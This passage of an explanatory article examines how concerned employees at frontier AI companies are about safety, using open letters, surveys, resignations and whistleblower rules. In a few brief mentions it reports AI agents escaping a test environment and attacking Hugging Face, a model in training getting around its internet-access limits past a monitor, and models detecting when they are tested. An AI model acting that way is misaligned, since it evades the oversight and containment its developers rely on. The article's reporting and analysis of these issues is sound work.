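Any estimate of how many employees share the worry depends mostly on the nine in ten who did not sign the letter. Some may never have seen it, some may dislike government involvement, and others may have thought the letter too weak. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, complained that "emerging risks" could mean either models that break out of test environments or machines that replace people. Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is ambiguous but thinks the drafters were right to make it so, because it allowed people with different views to sign. He also says the letter shows unmistakably that many employees are terrified of what may come next, but it can't show that if its drafters worded it so that people who are not terrified could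 sign too.

The companies' endorsements make the count even harder to interpret. At Anthropic, signing meant publicly agreeing with the chief executive, so an employee who wasn't very worried had little reason to refuse and might have welcomed the chance to look responsible. An employee who thought Anthropic itself was the problem might have seen little point in a letter that Amodei had signed. Both effects may be small, since most people signed on or before the first day, though colleagues may well have known who else was signing.

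The Meta employees who signed had less to gain. On the day the letter came out, Mark Zuckerberg said that his rivals' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and that tight control of AI would mean "abandoning our values", The Next Web reports. Meta's chief scientist had signed too, which gave them some protection, but they were still disagreeing with the head of their company. A signature from Meta is therefore probably better evidence of personal concern than one from Anthropic, though Anthropic had nearly nine times as many. The Right to Warn letter of 2024, in which current and former employees asked AI companies for more freedom to criticise them, had only 13 signatories.

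Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, raised another objection to the executives' signatures: "It is their company. They could just stop." The executives have a partial defence in the prisoner's dilemma, and the objection doesn't apply to ordinary employees, who can't slow their company down. A public appeal is one of the few things those employees can do.

### What the signers wrote

By the evening of the first day, 70 of the 1,134 signers (6%) had added a public comment. The comments show which worries these people had in mind when they signed, but not how common an opinion was, because commenting was voluntary.

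Several wrote about competition. Jon Wolverton, a software engineer at Google, felt that it was forcing all the AI companies "to minimize their work on catastrophic risks". His colleague Swante Scholz worried that Google was contributing to the race. Hadfield didn't think the current pace was dangerous, but said he had seen competition pressure companies to cut corners on safety. None of the three named a launch or a test that a company had cut short.

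Others doubted that their colleagues could understand the models in time. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that safety teams have to rush every few months to prevent new risks and will eventually face problems that take longer to solve. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, expected new models every couple of weeks that would significantly raise the stakes of misuse and misalignment. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google thought developers could test whether an AI behaves well, but not whether it will keep doing so "when it matters". Apollo Research and METR had a similar problem when they tested OpenAI's models.

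The signers disagreed about the remedy. Carroll thought the world might urgently need an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development, which goes well beyond the text he signed. Joshua Achiam, also of OpenAI, hoped any new powers for governments would not be excessive. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, an AI company whose chief scientist also signed, feared a badly designed slowdown would leave control of AI in a few hands. Jacob Coxon and his company's chief executive both signed shortly before Coxon resigned in September.

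Brandon Houghton of OpenAI objected that rules covering only public models may lead companies to move their most advanced systems into private use, where few people can examine them. In that case, he wrote, "we may slow access without slowing the frontier." His comment suggests that some people who want slower AI development may not want later releases, since someone with his concern could reasonably prefer that a company release a model rather than keep using it in secret.

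### The Gladstone interviews

Interviews can reach people who would never sign a letter. In 2022 the US State Department commissioned Gladstone AI, a small consultancy, to study the security risks of advanced AI. For the resulting report, *Defense in Depth*, published in March 2024, Gladstone's researchers spent more than a year interviewing over 200 people, including government officials, outside experts and workers at companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. They chose people with relevant knowledge, partly through their own contacts, rather than at random. Only some of the 200 worked at AI companies, so the total isn't a count of worried employees.

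One insider told Gladstone that their laboratory was lax about safety because it did not want to slow down its work. Another thought their laboratory couldn't contain the very powerful AI it expected to build soon. Many technical staff privately doubted that their employers' security would withstand a sustained theft attempt by a skilled attacker. Jeremie Harris, who co-wrote the report, told TIME that some people were deeply concerned about how managers' incentives affected important decisions.

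Gladstone also informally asked technical staff to estimate the chance that an AI incident would have global and irreversible effects during 2024. Their answers ranged from 4% to 20%. The year passed without one, which was the likely outcome even if the highest estimate was right. The estimates were still very high for a single year, since a 20% risk repeated for five years gives a 67% chance of at least one such incident. Gladstone warned that the estimates were probably biased.

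Anonymity presumably made people franker, but readers can't tell how senior the speakers were or whether two complaints concerned the same company, and they can't ask a worker's colleagues for the other side. The worry about containment looks more reasonable now that OpenAI's agents have escaped from a test environment, though nobody outside Gladstone can say whether the person who raised it worked at OpenAI. Gladstone also used the interviews to argue for strict new limits on AI training, so it had a reason to emphasize the most alarming accounts.

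### AI researchers at large

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has come closer to a proper survey by asking researchers who recently published at leading AI conferences and journals the same kinds of questions. In three editions, it asked them to divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The worst was "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example.

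| Year of survey | Respondents | Response rate | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% |

AI Impacts published a newer edition in September 2026. The 2023 answers predate the Hugging Face attack and most of the systems that worried the people who signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

Wording made a large difference to researchers' answers in a 2023 survey. AI Impacts asked some of them for the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and their median answer was 5%. It asked others for the chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and their median answer was 10%. This makes little sense if both groups had settled opinions, because the second danger is one form of the first and so can't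 be likelier. Respondents probably found the second danger easier to imagine because it was more specific. The answers show that many researchers take the possibility seriously, but they depend too much on wording to be used as measurements of the risk.

The low response rate could cause a different kind of error. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of those who answered in 2023 gave extinction or something as bad at least a 10% chance. Only about 15% of those invited replied, so using the lower figure, the true share among everyone invited would be about 6% (0.15 × 38%) if none of the others agreed, and 91% if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, and people who didn't reply were probably busy rather than moved by strong views. But with more than five in six people not replying, even a sample of 2,778 could be unrepresentative.

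In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts also asked respondents which rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress. If employees of the frontier developers were divided in the same way, a letter like *Pacing the Frontier* could still collect a thousand signatures, because those who wanted faster progress would not sign it.

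We have no good reason to assume that employees are divided in the same way, though. AI Impacts surveyed people who publish papers, many of them at universities, so it missed some company researchers whose work is unpublished. It also left out most of the engineers, security staff and product managers who prepare a launch. People who choose to work at Anthropic because they fear AI may be more worried than the average researcher, while people who have spent years building a product may be less worried. And an employee's answer about extinction in the long run doesn't show whether they thought last month's model needed more testing. Somebody would have to ask employees about a particular launch to find that out. A random sample of 400 would give the answer to within about 5 percentage points, provided that nearly all of them replied and trusted that their managers would never see their answers.

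## What employees who resigned or spoke on the record said

Nobody has published a survey like that, so the closest substitute is what individual employees have said under their own names, usually while leaving. Their statements tend to mix accounts of what happened at work with predictions about what more powerful AI will do. Colleagues can confirm or dispute the accounts, such as a claim that a safety team didn't get the computing power it was promised. Working inside a company helps a great deal in describing what happened there, but less in predicting what AI will do. Insiders may know how fast unreleased models are improving, but they have no more experience than anyone else of machines smarter than people.

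### Six departures before 2026

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make today's AI possible, left Google in May 2023 to discuss the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on the company. He feared that machines would outsmart people sooner than he had expected, and that Google and Microsoft had begun a competition that might be impossible to stop. He also said Google had acted very responsibly. Google replied that it remained committed to a responsible approach.

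Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment, resigned in May 2024 (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He and Ilya Sutskever had run the Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI much smarter than people. Leike said that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2025). Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

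Fortune also reported that the Superalignment team never got the 20% of OpenAI's computing power that the company had promised it. This supports Leike's charge and gives less reason to doubt it because he soon joined Anthropic, a rival. But the team was studying how to control future systems, so its shortage of computing power doesn't show that OpenAI cut short the tests on a model it was about to launch.

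William Saunders, who worked on the same problem and also left in 2024, compared OpenAI to the Titanic. According to NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?*, he said that many people there thought they could be three years away from "something dangerous". In September 2024, he told a Senate subcommittee that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass its access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. The claim is firsthand, and lying to Congress is a crime. It concerns theft rather than early release, but thieves could use a stolen model before the company had finished testing it.

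Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 until April 2024, according to Fortune (2024). NDTV reports that he left because he had lost trust in its leaders' ability to manage superintelligent systems. *העולם לא מוכן לבינה מלאכותית כללית* (לוינטר, 2025) reports that he had told them the company was too eager to build artificial general intelligence and that its race to be first was reckless. When he and others published the Right to Warn letter in June 2024, OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record and welcomed rigorous debate. Neither side could easily prove its point because they disagreed about how OpenAI would handle a system that didn't yet exist.

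Miles Brundage, a co-author of the 2019 paper on cooperation between AI companies, spent more than six years at OpenAI and became its senior adviser on readiness for AGI. When he left in October 2024, he wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready", as quoted in Obsolete's *End of an Era*. He didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial, and he added that a company can be unready today and still be on course to be ready in time. He wanted to publish more freely. OpenAI offered to support his work, but it disbanded his team and reassigned the team's work.

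Steven Adler, who had worked on the safety of new products at OpenAI, announced in January 2025 that he had left. Fortune reported that he called the race to AGI a risky gamble. He said that no company had solved alignment and that racing faster made a solution in time less likely. His warning concerned the pace of the whole industry, which OpenAI could not have changed alone.

### Jacob Coxon

Until 2026, departing staff aimed most of their public criticism at OpenAI. That February, Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". He wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that he didn't give a specific reason for leaving. NDTV says he highlighted "major internal friction", which is a lot to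 infer from his remark about values, since he could have been thinking of a launch, a research budget or his own choices.

Coxon was much more direct when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He was 27, had studied mathematics at Cambridge and had won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'*. He had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, so unlike Leike, Saunders and Sharma, he had worked on making models more capable. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, the Associated Press reported in ABC7's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

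Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* reproduces most of what he wrote. He said neither company was acting responsibly and both were "gambling with our lives". He thought many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake, while people at Anthropic had, but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. He said executives and senior researchers chose sensible-sounding words for the press but expressed fear in private. He was hopeful about agreements between American companies to slow down, but thought preventing a global race might require a sacrifice as large as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

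The next day he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about the future, saying, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He had also told the Wall Street Journal that Anthropic's safety efforts were earnest. He had seen colleagues who were privately afraid, models that detected when someone was testing them, and what he called perhaps excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pressing on.

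"Gambling with our lives" is therefore his judgement of where both companies are heading. Anyone who saw only the famous posts could easily have mistaken it for a report of a dangerous launch he had witnessed. According to The Irish Times, he described his decision to quit as "mostly a gradual emotional thing" that eventually snapped, which explains why he left but adds no new facts about the models.

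Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, two months short of the point at which employees start to own their shares. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills. He still had shares in OpenAI, which he was criticising just as harshly. He gave up one stake and put the value of another at risk, which shows that he was sincere and is a good answer to anyone who thinks such warnings are advertising. He could still be wrong about the future. His thread contained no internal documents, so at first his word was the only evidence for the claim about private fear.

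Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the same day: "Jacob is correct here—we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and that researchers only have methods that "nudge" AI towards better behaviour. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that AI companies needed to slow down. Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would "kill us all".

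Hubinger, one of the most prominent people to support Coxon publicly, did not fully agree with Coxon. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best", but conceded that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. He said the risk from present models was low. He feared what might happen once AI improves itself, which Anthropic had said was happening faster than it expected.

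Neither company immediately responded to the Associated Press, which noted that Anthropic had recently promised to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Six employees told the New York Times, in an article reprinted by The Irish Times, that some staff at the companies had urged top executives to pause development. Other staff joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed. At a staff meeting that week, Altman said that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals.

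OpenAI had probably planned to delay its share offering, one of the largest in history, before Coxon's posts. Nolan reported the morning after Coxon's resignation that the offering had already slipped towards the next year. Globes credits the posts with the delay because Altman told Fortune soon afterwards that it would be inadvisable for OpenAI to go public in 2026 and cited concern about safety, but the article allows that OpenAI may only have announced a delay it had already planned. Amodei had probably also started his essay calling for a slower pace before the posts, since the 3,800-word plan came out only four days after them.

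### The author of OpenAI's safety reports

More people left over the following weeks. Punto Informatico's *Ha scritto i report sulla sicurezza di OpenAI, poi se n'è andato* lists Robert O'Callahan, Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels of Google DeepMind and Joe Benton of Anthropic. David Robinson, who left OpenAI at the start of October, had been closer to release decisions than any of the earlier critics. In his three and a half years there, he led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. Mowshowitz writes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that Robinson was the lead writer of Astra's system card.

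Robinson published his reasons in The Atlantic on 3 October. He wrote that OpenAI "springs from one launch to the next" without the care he thought it needed, as quoted in Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. He also wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with experience of making aeroplanes fly safely or keeping nuclear reactors from melting down.

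Robinson's other examples are incidents that the companies disclosed themselves. OpenAI improved its security after its agents attacked Hugging Face, but a model in training later got around the limits on its internet access. The monitoring system was supposed to shut the model down automatically but only alerted staff, according to Globes's account of the essay. Anthropic had accidentally switched off some of its own safeguards through incorrect settings. Robinson blames a fast and flexible way of working that lets ordinary mistakes through.

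Robinson mainly criticises iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of learning from each release. He argues that trial and error almost guarantees occasional failures, that these get worse as models become more capable, and that eventually there may be no chance to try again. An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary, according to NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI’s Latest Safety Lead Exit*. OpenAI had done both that autumn, but it had paused after things went wrong, which is the pattern Robinson was criticising.

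Joshua Achiam, who still worked at OpenAI, called the core of the critique "substantial and correct". He thought that safety practices good enough for the models of a year earlier could no longer prevent serious incidents. Brundage went further and said he regretted helping spread the idea of iterative deployment. He objected to companies shipping products with known flaws in order to launch sooner, when doing so taught them nothing extra, though he accepted learning from experience what a company can't learn any other way. Roon, also of OpenAI, disagreed. He called iterative deployment "a massive success" and said that if models have become too dangerous to scale much further, the company will have learned that through iterative deployment.

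Brundage's distinction is the most useful point in this exchange because it can be applied to a single launch. Roon's defence works for faults that nobody had found before the release. If testers already know about a fault, releasing the model can show how often users run into it, but the company didn't need the release to find the fault.

Robinson helped write the rules and reports that he now considers inadequate, so he was criticising his own work as well as his former employer. Achiam remembered him as sober and without fixed opinions about extinction, and most of the failures Robinson describes are mundane. Mowshowitz considers this focus on mundane failures a shortcoming. He thinks Robinson is asking for precautions that OpenAI needed six months earlier and that won't be enough for superintelligence.

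Vie McCoy, a researcher who announced a departure from OpenAI in early December, doesn't consider extinction the most likely outcome, but expects people to end up ruled by machines, with no real say in their future. McCoy calls this risk "p(zoo)", a play on p(doom), the field's slang for the probability of catastrophe. Amar Ujala's *ओपनएआई के शोधकर्ता ने दिया इस्तीफा* reports that McCoy had come to feel that work at OpenAI wasn't helping to prevent this outcome, and that voluntary slowdowns by companies would not be enough.

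The response to Coevcon, a conference due to open in San Francisco on 4 December, also prompted McCoy to leave and work full-time on Coevolution, a movement for humans and AI to develop together. The plans include AI that reads signals from the brain and helps people become more capable. McCoy disagrees with OpenAI about what to build and how fast, but does not object to a particular release.

### Ten per cent of what?

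Several current and former employees have given numerical estimates of the risks they fear. Some did so on camera for Palisade Research, a nonprofit that published a series of interviews at frominside.ai after Coxon resigned. Palisade interviewed 22 people who work or have worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, and had released 12 of the interviews when SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* described them.

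| Person | Position | Estimate | Of what | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Evan Hubinger** | Anthropic | ">10%" | AI kills all humans | "Within the next decade" |
| **Neel Nanda** | Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Human extinction | No date |
| **Geoffrey Irving** | Formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Human extinction | No date |
| **Daniel Kokotajlo** | Formerly OpenAI | 70% | Catastrophic harm, perhaps extinction | No date |

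Hubinger wrote in his reply to Coxon, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Nanda, Irving and Kokotajlo all appear in the Palisade series, though Kokotajlo's 70% figure is older. Nanda considers his own figure absurdly high, meaning that nobody should accept such a risk. Irving compares the odds to a coin toss.

The estimates aren't directly comparable, because Kokotajlo's includes harms short of extinction and only Hubinger's has a time limit. Hubinger thinks the risk from present models is low, so he doesn't spread his 10% evenly over the ten years, which would be a little over 1% a year. He could support every launch Anthropic has made and, without contradiction, want the company to stop before it builds something much more capable.

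The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* points out that nobody can test such predictions. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to compare them, and if it survives, that would settle very little. Suppose one researcher puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10% and another puts it at 1%. The first gives survival a 90% chance and the second 99%, so survival would favour the second by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1.

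In the newest AI Impacts survey, carried out in December 2024, researchers' median estimate of the probability of extinction or a similar loss of power was 10%, and the average was 18%. AI Impacts received answers from 1,489 people, about a tenth of those it contacted. Hubinger's and Nanda's estimates are close to that of the typical researcher who answered, while Irving's and Kokotajlo's are far higher. There is therefore no sign in Hubinger's and Nanda's estimates that they have seen something frightening that their peers outside the companies don't know about.

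Palisade admits its sample isn't representative. It found people through its own contacts, people with something to say were the most likely to take part, and safety teams are heavily over-represented. It also says it broadly agrees with Coxon. Only one of the 12, Jeffrey Ladish, had worked at Anthropic, and he had left because he thought AI needed real government oversight. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers they should be suspicious of her because a lab paid her.

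People who resign with a public warning are even less typical. Sharma, Coxon, Benton and Zarkesh all left Anthropic in 2026. Even if all four left over safety, that is fewer than one in a thousand of its staff. The small number is weak evidence of what their colleagues think, because quitting is a far greater sacrifice than signing a petition. People also leave for many reasons. Alberto notes in *The Singularity Paradox* that much of the movement is between AI companies, and that some who leave start new ones.

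Most of these witnesses also worked on safety or governance. They know how much time and computing power their own teams got, which is valuable evidence about priorities. They may know much less about why a launch had a certain date or how the security and product teams prepared for it. Robinson is the main exception, since he saw many teams' results combined in a single report.

### Why worried people stay

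Nanda says he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risks. The simplest argument for staying is that the company will train its next model with or without him, and if he left, the person examining it might take the danger less seriously than he does.

Suppose a careful researcher would catch 70% of the serious faults in a new model and their likely replacement would catch 60%. If the model has ten such faults, the researcher's resignation lets one more through. To make up for that, the resignation would have to do some good elsewhere, such as leading to a new law or persuading the company to test for longer.

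This argument is much stronger for Nanda than for someone like Coxon. Making a model more capable does nothing by itself to catch faults, so if Coxon's replacement was equally good, his departure made the world no less safe. If the replacement was worse, his departure slowed the race slightly, which is what he wanted. Employees who build capabilities can still claim to influence their managers or hope to earn money for good causes, but they can't claim that faults would go unnoticed without them.

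The other reason to stay is influence. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, the podcaster Rob Wiblin argues that staff who object loudly have achieved a remarkable amount for modest effort. He says that many people in the companies want to do the right thing, and that managers fear employees will decide they work for the bad guys, making it harder to hire and keep talent. This threat works only while the company can still lose the employee, so a researcher has more power over it before resigning than afterwards. Wiblin also thinks it is sometimes right to quit and speak out. A few departures make it more believable that the remaining staff might leave too.

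Companies have also been founded on reasoning like Nanda's. Alberto says xAI was founded to stop Anthropic from winning, Anthropic to stop OpenAI, and OpenAI to stop DeepMind. He leaves out many other motives, but he is right that this reasoning can justify any number of new competitors. Each founder believes a careful company is replacing a careless one, but the result is one more company in the race. Zarkesh came to a similar view of his former employer.

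According to SMARTmania, Irving told Reuters that the companies overstate how much the problem is purely one of coordination, and that they could simply stop on their own. If he is right, a careful employee at a company that chooses not to stop is reducing a danger that the company could remove.

### Careful employees in a careless company

Careful, honest employees can still help produce a reckless decision. Suppose five teams each check a different part of a new model. Each team is 95% sure its part is safe and considers a 5% risk acceptable. If the risks are independent, the chance that all five parts are safe is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. The company is therefore launching a model with about a 23% chance of at least one serious fault, which none of the teams would have accepted.

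Adding more conscientious people to the five teams helps only a little. The company needs somebody who adds up the risks and has the power to stop the launch, or further checks that catch what the teams miss. One independent check that finds nine faults out of ten would cut the risk from 23% to about 2%. Robinson admires this kind of redundancy in nuclear plants. It works only if the extra check is independent, and people working to the same launch date may miss the same faults as the teams.

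Financial incentives can also push a company to accept catastrophic risks. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, so a catastrophe that kills millions would cost them no more than bankruptcy. A company that weighed only its finances would accept some risk of catastrophe to avoid bankruptcy, even if every employee would choose bankruptcy. If half the team refused to do the work, the manager would have to listen, but an engineer who objects alone may lose a promotion without delaying the launch, because the manager can give the work to somebody else. Each engineer may therefore keep quiet while wishing that everyone would speak up.

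The most worried employees may leave first. Suppose a company starts with equal numbers of worried and unworried employees, and 20% of the worried and 5% of the unworried leave each year. Without new hiring, the worried make up 37% of the staff after three years, though nobody has changed their mind or been forced out. Hiring can speed up this decline if worried people stop applying. Obsolete reports that by October 2024 OpenAI had lost most of its most safety-conscious employees, while its staff had grown by nearly 1,000 people in about a year, to 1,700. At Anthropic, hiring may have had the opposite effect for a long time, because the company's reputation attracted people like Coxon.

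In the week Coxon resigned, the former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. It wants stronger safeguards and aims to help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments" together rather than as lone objectors. Mishkin suggested that people wondering whether to leave too also ask "how to use your leverage in staying". The coalition would need enough members in the teams that prepare a launch, since a company can more easily go ahead without many sympathisers in other departments than without a few of the people who run its tests.

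## What keeps employees from speaking

After Coxon resigned, many researchers discussed the risks in office messaging channels, in encrypted chats and at private dinners, The Irish Times reported. Very few of them speak publicly, so any group that wants AI company staff to object together has to reach people who mostly talk in private.

The number of public critics at a company depends on how many employees are worried and what share of them dare to speak. Suppose one company has 400 worried employees and 2% of them speak publicly, while another has 100 and 10% speak. Reporters will find eight critics at the first company and ten at the second, so the second will look slightly more troubled even though it has a quarter as many worried employees.

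The money employees can lose by speaking also affects which opinions the public hears. Someone who thinks the company is risking human survival may give up a fortune to say so, but someone who thinks last month's launch needed three more weeks of testing probably won't. The public record may therefore make concern look rarer and more extreme than it is.

Mowshowitz claims in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that current staff at AI companies hold back from speaking mainly because of cultural pressure, and sometimes because they lack permission, especially at Anthropic. He thinks this refutes the idea that the warnings are marketing, since a company that wanted to spread fear would let its employees talk. But a company could want its executives to deliver the warnings and everyone else to stay quiet. The pressure at Anthropic has limits. Hubinger and Marks kept working there after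 publicly backing Coxon, though the company might tolerate less from a junior engineer.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, which vest, or become the employee's own, after a set period of work. In May 2024 news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign a broad agreement or lose shares that had already vested. The agreement included a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company. Unlike a nondisclosure agreement, which protects information, such a clause also restricts opinions. Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the promise would have lasted indefinitely and covered criticism based on facts that were already public.

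*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, which put nearly $2 million at risk. Few people would do the same, even if they doubted that OpenAI would carry out its threat. For somebody with $2 million in vested shares, a 10% chance of losing them is an expected loss of $200,000, and the warning would mostly benefit other people.

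OpenAI quickly apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. In July 2024 insiders raised another problem. They said its nondisclosure agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before they took a concern to a regulator. OpenAI denied that it had ever barred such reports, and in October it published its policy on whistleblowing, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*

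The apology freed people who had already left OpenAI to speak, but it did not change the law. Bullock and Arnold note that any other AI company could still offer its staff similar terms. A court might refuse to enforce them against a genuine whistleblower, but the threat of a lawsuit can silence people who would have won. Because of OpenAI's terms, silence from former employees before May 2024 is also weak evidence of what they thought of the company.

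### The Right to Warn letter

A few weeks later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because those laws deal with illegal conduct, and many of the risks they feared were still legal. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

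1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested pay.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns about risk to its board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. It will support open criticism and let current and former employees raise such concerns publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
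4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

Six of the 13 signatories withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The group is tiny, but even people willing to sign a letter about the freedom to speak seem to have thought it unwise to be seen signing. For *Pacing the Frontier*, the anonymous share was about a quarter.

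OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline. Its promise about exit agreements had partly met the first principle. The fourth is the most demanding, because a company would have to tolerate employees publishing its confidential information, and the employee would initially judge whether the other channels had failed.

### Two attempts to measure silence

In October 2026, the press article *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that 82% of AI workers had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. When asked why, 42% said they feared being blacklisted in the industry and 40% feared losing shares. The figures come from Movchan Agency, which published them on its own blog under a headline about "the people building AI".

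The 82% figure is weak evidence about frontier developers. "AI workers" could mean researchers at OpenAI or programmers at a small firm that builds customer service software on OpenAI's models. The figure can't be applied to the researchers without knowing how many of them answered and how the agency found them.

The question was also broader than the headline. Movchan asked about concerns over safety, capability or accuracy, so a person who once kept quiet about a chatbot that got delivery dates wrong would count among the 82%. The figure would also include someone who stayed silent in one meeting but objected in the next ten. A better survey would separate people who had no concern, people who raised one, and people who kept one to themselves.

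The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit founded in Berlin, designed a survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved the questions. It is open only to employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft AI. The questions cover what concerns employees could raise, what stops them, how companies assess concerns and which channels exist. AIWI has promised a report on the findings.

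Frightened people are hard to survey. AIWI doesn't record internet addresses or require respondents to name their employer, so it has to check by other means that they work at these companies, for example with trivial questions that only an insider could answer. Because AIWI recruits volunteers and campaigns for whistleblowers, people with a complaint may be more likely to take part. The most frightened may not trust any survey. The survey's results could show what obstacles employees face, but not what share of OpenAI's staff have kept quiet.

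### Reporting a concern inside the company

Most employees who object to something don't go to a journalist first. AIWI's *AI Companies* cites a 2021 report by the US financial regulator, which found that three-quarters of the recipients of its whistleblower awards had initially tried to solve the problem inside their organisations. A company can therefore correct a fault without the public hearing of it if employees trust its internal channel. Employees who don't trust the channel are left to choose between staying silent and leaking.

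AIWI compares what companies reveal about these channels. According to its table, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral all say they have a whistleblowing policy, but only OpenAI has published its policy. None has published results, such as how many reports it received and what happened to the people who made them. The Future of Life Institute, which grades companies on their safety practices in its AI Safety Index, also found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Mistral had not published their policies. It could hardly judge the policies as a result, and it called on companies to publish them.

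AIWI's rating of Anthropic is probably out of date. Transformer reported in late 2025 that Anthropic was about to publish its policy. In 2026, The Information wrote that OpenAI had updated its own policy after Anthropic took similar steps. Neither Meta nor Google's parent, Alphabet, answered when Transformer asked whether they would publish theirs.

A published policy for raising concerns may be too weak to persuade employees to speak. Transformer found OpenAI's original policy vague about how the company would protect people who used it. Reports went through OpenAI's legal team, which would also have to defend the company if a complaint led to a lawsuit. Most staff were employed at will, so OpenAI could dismiss them without giving a reason, and they stood to lose valuable future shares.

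Some employees don't know their company's policy and are afraid to ask. One told AIWI that it felt uncomfortable to inquire. A former insider said that a manager would automatically find out if an employee took training on how to report a concern. Another respondent expected that using an official channel would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Consequences such as a dull assignment or a missed promotion are harder to prove in court than a dismissal. These accounts are a few anonymous remarks collected by a campaigning organisation, but they describe an obstacle that a better-written policy wouldn't remove.

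Sayidali and colleagues write that in January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with those objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and her former colleagues may not be able to either. Those who suspect retaliation will be more careful about speaking up, whether or not it took place.

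Published results would help, provided readers don't treat every complaint as a bad sign. AIWI cites a George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American companies, in which companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. The study doesn't prove that the reports prevented the fines and lawsuits, since well-run companies may simply get more reports. But if an AI company launched models every month for a year and received no safety complaints, the lack of complaints would be weak evidence that the launches were safe.

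### Which warnings the law protects

Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish certain people for giving certain information to certain recipients. An employee who falls outside any of these limits may have no protection. Bullock and Arnold write that the most important existing law for AI companies is California's general whistleblower statute. It protects employees who report lawbreaking, but not those who report that their employer is about to do something dangerous but legal.

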